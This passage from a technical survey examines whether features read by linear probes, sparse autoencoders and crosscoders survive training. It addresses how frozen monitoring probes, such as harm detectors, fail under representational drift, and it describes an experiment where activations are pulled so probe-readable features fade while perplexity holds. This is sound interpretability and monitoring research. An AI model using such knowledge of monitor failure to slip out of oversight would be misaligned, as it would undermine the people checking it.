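Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q makes that trace as large as possible. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which for this problem is XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals tr(ΣUᵀQV). The product UᵀQV is itself orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when they all equal 1. This happens when

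Q = UVᵀ

The least-squares map needs many pairs of old and new activations. For activations of 256 numbers, A has 65,536 entries, and with 256 inputs or fewer it can usually match every old activation exactly, even if the new activations are random numbers. The frozen probe would then reproduce its old scores on those inputs even though the model had lost everything. The researcher therefore has to score the repaired probe on inputs not used in the fit, as Duan did. The choice of texts matters too, because the fit can't determine the map along directions in which the paired activations don't vary.

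### A repaired probe is a linear probe on the new activations

Suppose the frozen probe gives an old activation y the score y·w + b. Applied to a mapped new activation, it gives

((x − μ_new)A + μ_old)·w + b = x·(Aw) + (b + μ_old·w − μ_new·Aw)

The right-hand side is a linear probe on x, with weights Aw and a new offset. Mapping the new activations back to the old probe is therefore the same as transferring the probe to the new activations. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* uses the Procrustes version of this formula to transfer a classifier from one network to another, and always transfers the offset with the weights. If a researcher transferred only the weights, the AUC would not change, but the alarm threshold could be wrong.

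By this identity, the repaired probe is a linear probe on the new activations, with weights Aw. If it works on fresh inputs, the feature has survived in the refit test's sense, because a linear probe can still read it. The repaired probe's AUC is a lower bound on the best linear probe's AUC. If the repaired probe fails, the feature may still have survived, because a linear probe with different weights may work.

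For the least-squares map, A = X⁺Y, so the repaired weights are Aw = X⁺(Yw), where Yw contains the frozen probe's scores on the old activations, with their mean subtracted. Repairing the probe is therefore equivalent to training a new linear probe on the new activations to predict the old probe's scores, so the repaired probe inherits the old one's faults. For example, if the old probe reacted to alarming words rather than to harm, the repaired probe will too.

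### How a surviving feature can fail the test

In the two-dimensional example, the scatter around (0, 0) and (2, 0) represents everything else the activation encodes, and the map has to reproduce that too. If training rotates the whole activation by 90 degrees, including the scatter, the least-squares map rotates it back, and the frozen probe works as well as it did before.

If only the feature turns, from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and everything else stays put, no linear map can undo the change. A quarter turn would be right for the feature and wrong for the rest, so the fit compromises. When half of the paired texts contain the feature, the repaired probe gives the first number twice the weight of the second, although only the second now carries the feature. Its AUC is 0.74, while a refitted probe scores 0.92. When only 1 percent of the paired texts contain the feature, the fit almost ignores it,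 because the feature then contributes very little to the total variance:

| What changes | Paired texts with the feature | Frozen probe | Repaired probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything turns by 90 degrees | any share | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Only the feature turns by 90 degrees | 50% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Only the feature turns by 90 degrees | 1% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Only the feature shrinks to a tenth | any share | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

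In the third row, the feature is as readable as before, but a researcher using the realignment test would conclude that it was lost. Home addresses are rare in ordinary text, so a researcher who wants to repair a detector for them should add texts likely to contain some, even if those texts are unlabeled.

Csiszárik and colleagues found related failures in image networks. They took pairs of networks trained from different starting weights and used a linear map to feed the first part of one into the remaining part of the other. Training the map to make the combined network give the right outputs preserved nearly all of the accuracy in one architecture and avoided a breakdown in another. Fitting the map by least squares on the activations alone caused accuracy to break down at several layers. The information and a suitable linear map both existed, but least squares hadn't found that map. The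 gap also appeared when they limited both kinds of map to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. They concluded that the variance along a direction is a poor guide to how much information it carries.

Fitting the map with labels would turn the test for a single probe back into the refit test, because with a free choice of A the weights Aw can be anything. Maps trained on a task can also mislead. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that such maps often made a layer appear more similar to some other layer of the same network than to itself. It attributes this to training on the task, which produces activations that happen to give good answers but are unlike any the network normally receives. It recommends fitting on the activations alone. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) objects that this can be too harsh, because the fit ignores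 which directions the later layers need. Both papers can be right, since a fit without labels produces some false reports of loss but its successes are easier to believe.

### Size and readability

The last row of the table is different, because there the map fails for a good reason: enlarging the shrunken feature enlarges the noise too. The same holds in any number of dimensions. Let δ be the vector between the averages of the two groups and S the covariance matrix of the noise, which records its variance in every direction. If the noise is normal and the same in both groups, the best linear probe separates them by

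D = √(δᵀS⁻¹δ)

and its AUC is Φ(D/√2). An affine map with matrix A changes δ to Aᵀδ and S to AᵀSA. When these go into the formula, A cancels, provided it has an inverse, and D stays the same. If A has no inverse, it discards some directions and D can only fall. No affine map can therefore raise the best achievable AUC. It can only help an old probe get closer to it.

Restoring size still matters when the noise has shrunk along with the feature. If every activation shrank tenfold, the AUC would stay at 0.92, but a probe with its threshold at 1 would miss almost every positive example. The least-squares map would make the threshold work again by multiplying everything by ten, but the Procrustes map can't change lengths.

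### Checking that the map deserves the credit

Two controls test whether a recovery really comes from matching the checkpoints. The first replaces the fitted map with a random orthogonal one. This preserves all distances between activations but points the feature in an arbitrary direction, almost at right angles to the frozen probe, so the AUC should be near 0.5. If the probe still seems to recover, something is wrong with the scoring.

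The other control shuffles the pairs, so the researcher fits the map from new activations to the old activations of other inputs. This removes the correspondence between inputs but keeps the number of examples, the averages and the flexibility of the map the same. With many shuffled pairs, XᵀY is close to zero, so the least-squares map sends nearly everything to the average old activation and the frozen probe can't tell inputs apart. If the probe recovered anyway, that would mean the map was flexible enough to restore its performance without any real match.

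The usual measure is the recovery fraction, the AUC gained by mapping divided by the AUC the frozen probe had lost. It can be negative because a frozen probe usually still does better than chance, and a bad map lowers its AUC toward chance. If a probe falls from 0.92 to 0.76 and a random map lowers it to 0.50, the recovery is −0.26/0.16, or about −1.6. Duan ran both controls and got large negative recoveries throughout, while the properly fitted maps repaired every detector that needed it.

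The shuffled pairs in the second control should come from different documents, because shared content can make the control unreliable. Dingeto ran into this problem in a different experiment, which deliberately scored probes against the wrong activations. Moving every activation down by one row gave a score of 0.163, well above chance, because neighboring rows often came from the same document and encoded the same facts. Moving them by half the dataset brought the score down to chance.

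### Dingeto's experiment on drift

Much of Dingeto's work uses short synthetic stories, so that the content of every activation is known. Each story fills a template with one of 20 names, one of 12 places and one of 12 objects, then gives a fixed sentence, then an activity and an ending. Dingeto trained small transformers from scratch on 120,000 of these stories. The models have eight layers and activations of 256 numbers, and the probes use the fourth layer's activations at the fixed sentence. By then the model has processed the name, place and object, but it can't have any information about the ending.

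To test for drift, Dingeto trained networks from three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, fitted probes to each network, and then continued training. The frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in all three networks. Each network's probes were also at chance when applied to the other two networks, in all six pairings. An affine map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of unlabeled activations restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases.

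Only three of those nine cases are drift over training. The other six compare networks that never shared a set of directions, so nothing drifted between them. They still show that similar training can lead separate networks to encode the same content in forms that an affine map can match. So if a network lost a feature during training and later relearned it from scratch, an affine map might well repair the old probe, just as it did between networks with different seeds. Success at the later checkpoint therefore proves that the feature is present at that point, but doesn't rule out that it was lost earlier. To show that the feature persisted, the researcher has to repeat the test at checkpoints in between.

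Dingeto estimated that rotation accounts for about half of the recovery by comparing the Procrustes map with other kinds of map. Maps of rank 1 or 4, which can act along only one or four independent directions, recovered almost nothing. Nearly full recovery required stretching and shearing with a rank of about 16 to 64.

Two of the three cases in this comparison are between seeds, so the finding that rotation explains about half of the drift over training rests on one network. The rank of the correction needed may also depend on the data as much as on the drift. Linear probes can need up to 41 dimensions to tell apart 20 names, 12 places and 12 objects (19 for the names and 11 for each of the others), so a correction along four directions could hardly have repaired all of these probes, however the network had changed. A probe for a single yes-or-no property might need far fewer dimensions.

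### How much of drift is rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares checkpoints of Pythia-70m, a small public language model, from steps 3,000 and 143,000 of its original training. Without a map, the share of variance explained at the third layer was −0.86, which is worse than predicting the average every time. The best rotation raised it to 0.73, compared with 0.907 within a single checkpoint. Rotation thus closed about nine tenths of the gap, much more than the half in Dingeto's result. But the two results measure different things. Explained variance depends mostly on the few directions in which activations vary most, so a rotation could fit those well while leaving a weaker feature misaligned.

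The paper also reports that the best rotation R was 16.81 away from the identity matrix, which represents no rotation, whereas a random rotation would be about 32 away. In 512 dimensions, a distance of 16.81 means an average cosine of 0.72 between a direction and its rotated version, or an angle of about 44 degrees. If nothing else had changed, a typical frozen probe would have kept 72 percent of its separation over almost all of training. Dingeto's probes fell to near chance in 1,500 steps, so the speed of drift evidently varies a lot between settings.

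Before fitting a rotation, a researcher can get some idea of whether it will suffice by checking whether the dot products between activations have changed. A rotation preserves these dot products, which reflect how similar the activations are. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves an approximate converse, that if two models give approximately the same dot products for the same pairs of inputs, a rotation or reflection aligns them closely. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* makes a similar comparison with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that equals 1 when two checkpoints have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. It found that much of the drift roughly preserved this pattern, except in the earliest stage of the network, where even neighboring checkpoints scored only about 0.64.

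A high CKA doesn't show that a particular feature kept its place in the pattern. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that the directions with the most variance dominate the score, so it can miss meaningful changes in the others. The Procrustes error performed consistently well on the same tests. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) prove in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that when the Procrustes distance between two sets of activations is small, the best linear readouts from the two give similar results on average. The readouts can also be similar when the distance is large. Their result is an average over many possible properties, while a monitor's operator usually cares about one.

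### Dingeto's experiment on collapse

In the collapse experiment, Dingeto used the same kind of story model and pulled its activations toward what a second network could rebuild from a verbal description. Freshly trained probes lost accuracy at every pull strength and initialization tested, while perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, stayed the same.

This happens because a description leaves out some information. Suppose the second network can rebuild the first number of an activation but always sets the second number to its average. Each step that moves the activation toward its reconstruction then shrinks the variation in the second number, and a feature encoded there fades. The reconstruction improves because the activation now contains less information that the description could leave out.

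It isn't very surprising that perplexity didn't change, because the stories never mention the place or the object again after the fixed sentence. A model that drops them at that point predicts the remaining text just as well. The name does come up again, but a transformer can attend to the word where it first appeared and doesn't have to keep a copy in this activation.

Dingeto concludes that no realignment exists in this case. That follows from the identity above, since a frozen probe repaired by an affine map would be a working linear probe on the new activations, and training fresh probes had failed to produce one. However, the inference assumes that fresh probes would have found the feature if it were still linearly readable. If the pull shrank a direction together with all the noise on it, a probe with large enough weights could read the feature as well as before. Most training methods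 penalize large weights, so a probe trained with one of them could miss it. A useful check would be to fit an unpenalized affine map from the new activations to the old ones and apply the old probes to the result. Dingeto also gives no accuracies for the fresh probes in this experiment, so the size of the loss is unknown.

The two experiments don't show that ordinary training only moves features. In a separate run on Pythia-160M, a larger model in the same family as Pythia-70m, Dingeto first trained the model to keep certain words readable, then continued with ordinary training. Afterward, even refitted probes lost much of their accuracy on those words.

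The evidence on realignment itself comes from a few small networks. Activations from the synthetic stories are probably easier to map than those from real text, because they all come from the same point in the same sentence and differ only in the details filled in earlier. Duan's repairs used more varied prompts and models with two and seven billion parameters, and they suggest that affine maps also work outside such settings.

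## Following individual features with sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Both tests so far measure survival with a probe for a property that someone labeled in advance. A researcher with labels for harmful requests can find out whether the model still encodes harmfulness, but learns nothing about the thousands of other features in the same activations. The score for a broad property can also stay high after the model loses a narrower feature. For example, a network that recognizes birds by beaks, feathers and open sky may still identify birds accurately after it stops encoding beaks. Researchers using the third criterion therefore first train a sparse autoencoder to learn a dictionary of features without labels, then check which of those features remain at the later checkpoint.

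### What a dictionary entry is

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x in two steps. It first computes a number for each entry i in its dictionary,

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then builds an approximation x̂ of the activation by adding up the entries' vectors d_i, each multiplied by its f_i(x), plus a fixed offset. Training adjusts the dictionary to make this sum small:

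‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)‖d_i‖

The first term is the error of the approximation. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active entry, so most entries stay at zero for any given input. A researcher interprets an entry by looking at the texts or images on which it is most active. For example, one entry may respond to plural nouns and another to penguins.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes each dictionary entry's activation with a linear probe and a cutoff, so a trained dictionary amounts to hundreds or thousands of frozen probes that needed no labels. Like any frozen probe, an entry can stop activating because the model now represents its feature along a different direction.

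### Three ways to follow an entry through training

The simplest design keeps the old dictionary. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder on the old checkpoint's activations, then run the later checkpoint's activations through the same autoencoder. If an entry stops activating, they apply a linear realignment map to the later activations and run them through the autoencoder again. Because the dictionary never changes, its entries don't have to be matched between checkpoints. But it has no entries for features that the model acquires later.

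The second design, SAE-Track, updates the dictionary along with the model. Xu, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, train a sparse autoencoder on the first checkpoint, then start each later checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous one's finished weights. An entry keeps its number throughout, so a researcher can look up entry 4,000 at any checkpoint and see what it responds to. Activations change little between neighboring checkpoints, so each later autoencoder needs only about a twentieth of the first one's training.

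A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It takes in the activations of all the checkpoints for the same text and computes a single activity level for each entry:

f_i = ReLU(Σ_c w_i^c·x_c + b_i)

Here c runs over the checkpoints. Each entry also has a separate vector d_i^c for each checkpoint, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild that checkpoint's activation. If a feature changes direction during training, its entry can have a different direction at each checkpoint. If a checkpoint doesn't encode the feature, the entry's vector there should shrink to zero. With two checkpoints, researchers usually compare the vectors by dividing the new one's length by the sum of both lengths. A value near 0 suggests that only the old checkpoint has the feature, a value near 1 that only the new one does, and a value near 0.5 that both do.

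### Old image features after new tasks

Filus and colleagues applied the first design to ResNet-18, a common image network, as it learned one task after another. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each. They also used tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, once with two tasks and once with ten, each with 20 classes.

The study compared four ways of training on the new tasks. Plain training does nothing to protect old knowledge. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the network to keep giving its old outputs. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. DER++ stores some old examples and the network's old outputs for them, and mixes both into the new training.

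For each task, they trained a dictionary with twice as many entries as the activation had numbers. They counted an entry as active if at least 5 percent of the task's images pushed it above its average level on the old checkpoint. Each active entry then had one or more of these outcomes after later training:

| Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|
| Retained | The entry is still active at the later checkpoint. |
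| Seemingly deleted | The entry is no longer active at the later checkpoint. |
| Recovered | A seemingly deleted entry becomes active again after linear translation. |
| Decodable | Translation fails, but a new linear probe can predict which images used to activate the entry, with an F1 score above 0. |
| Lost | Translation fails and the new probe's F1 score is 0. |

The scheme combines the two earlier tests. It applies the realignment test to one dictionary entry at a time to decide whether the entry is "recovered", and the refit test, with labels from the old dictionary, to decide whether it is "decodable".

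Many entries stopped activating, especially after plain training and EWC, and translation restored a large share of them. On two-task tiny-ImageNet with LwF, almost none were still inactive after translation. A more flexible, nonlinear translation did slightly worse in most cases, and where it helped, it restored only one to three more entries. Most of the recoverable change was therefore linear, at least for this kind of network.

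With ten tasks, the number of seemingly deleted entries grew as training went on. Translation still restored many of them, but the share declined slightly over later tasks under plain training, EWC and DER++. The new probes also became worse at predicting the old entries under plain training and DER++, while their scores barely changed under LwF.

Methods that preserved accuracy better didn't always preserve these entries better. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first task fell about 26 points after the network learned the second, both under plain training (from 93 to 67 percent) and under EWC (from 72 to 46). But new probes predicted the old entries much better after EWC than after plain training. DER++ kept accuracy at 86 percent, yet its old entries were harder to predict than EWC's. EWC's advantage may come partly from its lower starting accuracy, because a network that had learned the first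 task less well may have had fewer specialized features to disturb.

The activity rule counts how many images activate an entry but doesn't check that they are the same images. An entry that responded to birds before the new task and to just as many trucks afterward would count as retained. Filus and colleagues partly address this by comparing, for selected entries, the nine images that activated each most strongly before and after training. These usually shared a subject, such as penguins or brown, furry objects. One recovered entry's top images had mostly shown bison, plants and water, but later included a girl in a sombrero. Comparing activity image by image for every entry would be a stronger check.

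### Why an F1 score above zero proves little

Filus and colleagues found no entry that met their rule for "lost". That sounds like strong evidence against collapse, but the rule makes a finding of loss almost impossible. The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged images that are correct, with recall, the share of relevant images that the probe flags:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correctly flagged images, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of misses. The score is zero only if TP is zero, so one correct detection makes an entry "decodable".

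Suppose an old entry was active on 50 of 1,000 test images, and the new activations contain no information about it. Filus and colleagues trained their probes with balanced class weights, which make the rare positive examples count as much in total as the common negative ones. Without any useful information, such a probe would flag roughly half of the images. If it flagged each image on a coin toss, it would get about 25 right, with 475 false alarms and 25 misses, for an F1 of about 0.09. The chance of missing all 50 would be less than one in a quadrillion, so this rule would almost always count a completely erased feature as decodable.

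Filus and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary isn't absolute and that a very low F1 may mean only marginal recoverability. Their examples suggest that real information remained. The weakest example they show, from CIFAR-10 after plain training, had an F1 of 0.28 and a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies on positive and negative images, so guessing gives 0.5 however rare the positives are. But 0.75 is also evidence of a partial loss, because a probe on the old activations should have been close to perfect. The labels come from the old dictionary, which applies linear probes to those same activations.

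A more informative rule would use the baseline from *Erased, but Not Gone*, a probe's score on a network that never learned the old task. An entry could count as lost if its balanced accuracy was no higher than this baseline.

Frozen probes for the first task's classes also suggest some loss. On translated activations from the later checkpoint, they regained most of the lost accuracy, but they regained all of it only under LwF. The shortfall could come from lost information or from changes that a linear map can't undo.

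### Features that settle before their directions do

The SAE-Track study covers a much longer stretch of training. In a later version of the paper, Xu, Wang and colleagues followed Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and two versions of GPT-2, from random starting weights to the end of training. For the main model, with 410 million parameters, they trained the first dictionary on 300 million tokens and later ones on 15 million or fewer.

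They distinguish token-level entries, which respond mainly to one word or piece of a word, from concept-level entries, which respond to various tokens with a related meaning. One concept-level entry responded both to "authentication" and to a programming command for looking up a user's role. Token-level entries were present before the model had learned anything, as expected, because each token has its own vector at the model's input and a random network still passes on much of it. Concept-level entries formed gradually during training.

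In a random sample of 256 entries, some responded to the same token throughout training. Others began as noise and came to respond to a clear group of inputs, and some moved from one token to another or to a broader concept. Early in training, the entry for "firm" responded to the word in every sense, including "a firm mattress" and "hold firm". By the end, its strongest responses were all to "firm" in the sense of a company.

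The model may have learned to separate the two senses of "firm", and may now encode "a firm mattress" with another entry. The old entry has the same number at both checkpoints but represents a different feature, so anyone who tested it by its original meaning would report at least a partial loss, even though the model may still encode both senses.

To measure how features form, Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that most strongly activated each entry at the end of training and checked how similar the model's activations for those inputs were to each other at earlier checkpoints. They subtracted the average similarity between random inputs. For concept-level entries, this measure typically started low, rose and then leveled off. For token-level entries, it was usually high from the start.

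This procedure can follow how features present at the end of training formed, but it can't count features that disappeared earlier, because its inputs are chosen from the final checkpoint. The study's definition of a "formed" feature also excludes those that disappeared, since it requires a stable meaning that lasts until the end.

Early in training, most entries' vectors had a low cosine similarity with their final directions. The cosines then rose toward 1, but they were still changing after the entries' meanings had stabilized. An entry could therefore respond to the same kind of input at two checkpoints while its vector pointed in different directions, meaning that the feature had drifted without being lost.

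Some of this movement may come from the autoencoder rather than the model, because each new round of training can shift the vectors a little even if the activations stay the same. Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure backward, starting from the final dictionary, and saw the same overall pattern. The pattern therefore probably doesn't depend on the order of the checkpoints, but this test doesn't show how much the vectors would move if the model hadn't changed. To measure that, a researcher could continue training a dictionary on one unchanged checkpoint for the usual number of tokens and subtract the resulting movement from the total.

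In the small GPT-2 model, many features also suddenly seemed to disappear at once. Early in training, the cosine between random activations rose to nearly 1. The formation measure subtracts this cosine from a number that can't exceed 1, so it fell close to zero for every entry. Xu and colleagues call this "feature collapse", but a large offset shared by all activations would produce the same result without removing any feature. They found that it disrupted SAE-Track and recommend tracking from a later checkpoint when it happens.

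### One dictionary for several stages of training

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B learn grammar. For each model, they chose checkpoints where its accuracy on subject-verb agreement or its activations changed considerably. Pythia's accuracy, for example, rose from near chance after 128 million training tokens to over 90 percent after 4 billion, then stayed about the same up to 286 billion. They trained the crosscoders on the middle layer's activations, with 16,384 entries in each dictionary.

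To see which entries mattered for agreement, they estimated the effect of setting each one to zero on the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total over all the checkpoints. An entry with an effect of 3 at one checkpoint and 1 at another would get shares of 0.75 and 0.25. These are some of their results for Pythia, with checkpoints named by the number of training tokens:

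| What the entry responds to | Share at 1 billion | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Plural nouns, mostly for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Overall, entries for broader grammatical classes replaced entries for particular endings and words. In BLOOM, entries that served several languages replaced some that served only one. Entries kept changing even when accuracy was stable. Of the 24 Pythia entries that ranked in the top ten at one or more of the three checkpoints, 16 mattered mainly at a single checkpoint, seven of them at 4 billion tokens. By 286 billion tokens, those seven had lost most of their effect, though the model was about as accurate as before.

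These shares measure how much an entry is used, not whether the model still encodes the feature, and a share can fall even when use doesn't. If an entry's effect stays the same at one checkpoint and triples at another, its share at the first drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The entry for "man" had almost no effect at 4 billion tokens but a large one before and after. Another entry probably had the same effect for a while, or the crosscoder divided the information differently at that checkpoint, because it isn't plausible that the model stopped encoding such a common word and later learned it again.

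Bayazit and colleagues tested whether their measure identified the right checkpoint by removing the ten most important entries for each kind of agreement, one at a time. Their effect-based shares matched the relative damage at the checkpoints more closely than did the relative lengths of the entries' vectors, although vector length is the usual sign that a crosscoder feature has disappeared. The average rank correlations with damage were 0.945 for the shares and 0.787 for the lengths in Pythia, and 0.952 and 0.843 in OLMo.

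### How a dictionary can show a loss that didn't happen

The main objection to dictionaries is that their entries depend on the autoencoder's training as well as on the model. Xu and colleagues note that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different entries, since each in effect selects from a large pool of possible features. One may have a single entry for plural nouns, while the other has separate entries for plural nouns that refer to people and to objects. If a researcher trained a separate dictionary on each checkpoint and looked for matching entries, the general feature would appear to have been replaced by two new ones, even if the model hadn't changed.

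Training two dictionaries on the same checkpoint would show how many entries fail to match even when the model hasn't changed. Between checkpoints, only unmatched entries beyond that number would be evidence that the model changed. The split-half baseline serves the same purpose for probe directions.

Features can also merge. At an early BLOOM checkpoint, one dictionary entry for the main verb of a sentence responded only to English. If a multilingual entry later replaces it in the dictionary, the model may still encode everything the English entry represented.

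Some features have no dictionary entry. Filus and colleagues report that their dictionaries explained more than 60 percent of the variance in the activations, which could leave up to 40 percent unexplained. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's approximations, the model's prediction error rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion. Part of the difference arises because the early model already predicted poorly. But the later checkpoint evidently used information that the crosscoder missed, so a missing entry there is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

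#### Shrinkage and decoupling in crosscoders

Crosscoders avoid the problem of matching separate dictionaries, but training them with an L1 penalty can make a feature that two models share look as if it belongs to only one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens.

The first problem is shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length s to a checkpoint's activation whenever it is present. If the crosscoder rebuilds a contribution of length r in the same direction, the cost is

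(s − r)² + λr

which is lowest at r = s − λ/2, or at r = 0 if s is smaller than λ/2. Let λ be 1. A contribution of 2 at the old checkpoint becomes 1.5 in the crosscoder, but a contribution of 0.4 at the new one becomes exactly zero. The researcher would conclude that the feature had disappeared, when it still had a fifth of its original length.

Minder and colleagues call the second problem latent decoupling. Suppose a feature has length 1 at both checkpoints. If the crosscoder represents it with one shared entry at an activity level of 1, the penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The crosscoder can also use one entry for the old checkpoint and another for the new one, both active on the same inputs. The penalty is then 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1), which is also 2. Both solutions rebuild the activations equally well, so they have the same training loss. With separate entries, it looks as if one feature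 has vanished and another has appeared.

To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with its chat-tuned version. Their L1 crosscoder had 3,176 entries that seemed to exist only in the chat model. For each one, they found the multiple β of its contribution that best explained the base model's activations and divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 suggests the feature belongs to the chat model alone, and a ratio near 1 suggests both models have it equally.

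Minder and colleagues call this method Latent Scaling. It detects shrinkage when applied to the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and decoupling when applied to the part that it did rebuild. Most of the 3,176 entries failed at least one of the two checks. They also found pairs of entries, one supposedly unique to each model, whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction.

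The main remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which limits the number of entries that can be active across a batch of inputs. A shared entry counts once toward this limit and a separate pair counts twice, so training now favors sharing. The rule also doesn't directly penalize a vector's length, which removes the pressure to shrink weak contributions to zero. Most of the entries that appeared unique to the chat model in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed both checks.

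They also added groups of entries to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the early output came to the chat model's. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the candidate entries that looked more specific to the chat model closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked more specific did no better than the other half, or did worse. Vector lengths were therefore informative only in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

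Bayazit and colleagues used L1 crosscoders, so some of the disappearances they report may be false. Measuring effects instead of vector lengths doesn't solve the problem, because an entry whose vector has shrunk to zero can't have an effect, and each entry in a decoupled pair will seem to matter at only one checkpoint. This may have happened in OLMo, where one entry for regular plural nouns mattered only at 4 billion tokens and another only at 33 billion. A single feature that the crosscoder had split in two would produce the same pattern. Comparing the inputs that activate the two entries and retraining with BatchTopK could settle the question.

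#### Why these remedies don't settle the question of drift

Latent Scaling checks for a feature at the other checkpoint only along its existing direction. If the feature keeps its length but turns by 60 degrees, the ratio falls to about 0.5, and at 90 degrees it is about 0, the same as for an absent feature. This may matter little for light fine-tuning, but it matters more during pretraining, when directions can change a great deal. BatchTopK makes the crosscoder more likely to give a turned feature one entry with two directions, but this works only if the feature is active on similar inputs at both checkpoints. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish new features from old ones that now respond to different inputs.

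Researchers can check an apparent loss more directly with the test that Filus and colleagues use for their "decodable" category, but with a stricter threshold than theirs. They record which inputs activated the dictionary entry at the old checkpoint, train a probe to predict those inputs from the new checkpoint's activations, and compare the probe's score with a baseline. The probe can find the feature in any direction, even if the new dictionary has split, merged or missed it.

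## Testing whether the model still uses the feature

A newly trained probe can find a feature in any direction, even if no later part of the model uses it. Under the fourth criterion, a feature survives only if the model's output still depends on it.

The best argument for this criterion is that activations contain a lot of information that the model doesn't use. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, trained linear probes to distinguish Python keywords and function names in their normal role from the same words elsewhere, such as in a comment. In a network with random weights, the probes' median accuracy was 65 percent on a layer's output and 80 percent on the neurons inside it, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That network had learned no Python, so it couldn't have been using the distinction.

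In the two-dimensional example, a probe could still read the feature after it turned to an axis the later layers ignore, but those layers no longer used it. A smaller turn partly reduces the feature's effect on the later layers, unless they adjust. Suppose they compute a score r·x from the activation x, and the feature adds the vector δ to x. The feature then changes the score by r·δ. If r is (1, 0), this change is 2 for the original vector (2, 0), 1 after a 60-degree turn and 0 after a 90-degree turn, while a refitted probe is equally accurate in all three cases.

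### Ablation

A researcher can ablate a feature that lies along a unit vector v by replacing each activation x with x − (x·v)v, which removes all variation along v. If a set of neurons carries the feature instead, the researcher can set those neurons to zero.

The usual measure of damage is the rise in the model's loss. At each position, the loss in nats is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A rise of 0.40 nats multiplies p by e^−0.40, or about 0.67.

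Removing several thousand neurons will worsen the performance of almost any model, whatever those neurons do. The researcher therefore also removes many random sets of the same size and compares the damage. If removing the chosen set does more damage than removing every one of 320 random sets, the p-value is 1/321, or about 0.003.

The researcher also has to choose the tasks on which to measure the effect of removing a feature. A model might use its representation of harmful requests only when deciding whether to refuse. Removing that representation would then barely change the model's predictions on ordinary text, and a researcher who measured only those predictions would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped using the representation.

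### Python constructs in OpenCoder

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, used ablation to follow features through most of OpenCoder-1.5B's original training. Wilam used 35 of the model's public checkpoints, from 4 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. The features were 169 Python constructs, such as the for loop and the built-in function len.

For each construct, Wilam generated 720 prompts that use it in its normal role and 720 that contain the same word elsewhere, for example "for" inside a string. Wilam then calculated how much more strongly each of the model's 147,456 neurons responded to the first group than to the second, in units of that neuron's spread on ordinary code. The 5 percent of neurons with the largest differences (7,373) are the construct's carriers.

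#### Repeated measurement as a noise unit

Different prompts would give a somewhat different list of carriers even if the model hadn't changed. To measure this, Wilam generated every set of prompts twice, with the same basic code patterns but different names, values and surrounding code. At a trained checkpoint, the two lists typically shared 84 percent of their neurons, compared with 5 percent for random lists. A difference of 16 percent between two checkpoints is therefore not evidence that the model changed. The split-half baseline for probe directions works the same way.

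Wilam also compared the full profiles, which give one number per neuron, using the distance √(2(1 − c)), where c is the cosine between two profiles. The unit of noise is the distance between the two profiles from one checkpoint. Checkpoints 1,000 training steps apart differed by a median of 8.56 units at the start of the record and 3.56 at 84 billion tokens, so the method could detect changes over even the shortest interval available. The unit is somewhat too small because both versions reuse the same eight code patterns per construct, which leaves out the variation that other patterns would add.

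#### Behavior settled, but the carriers kept changing

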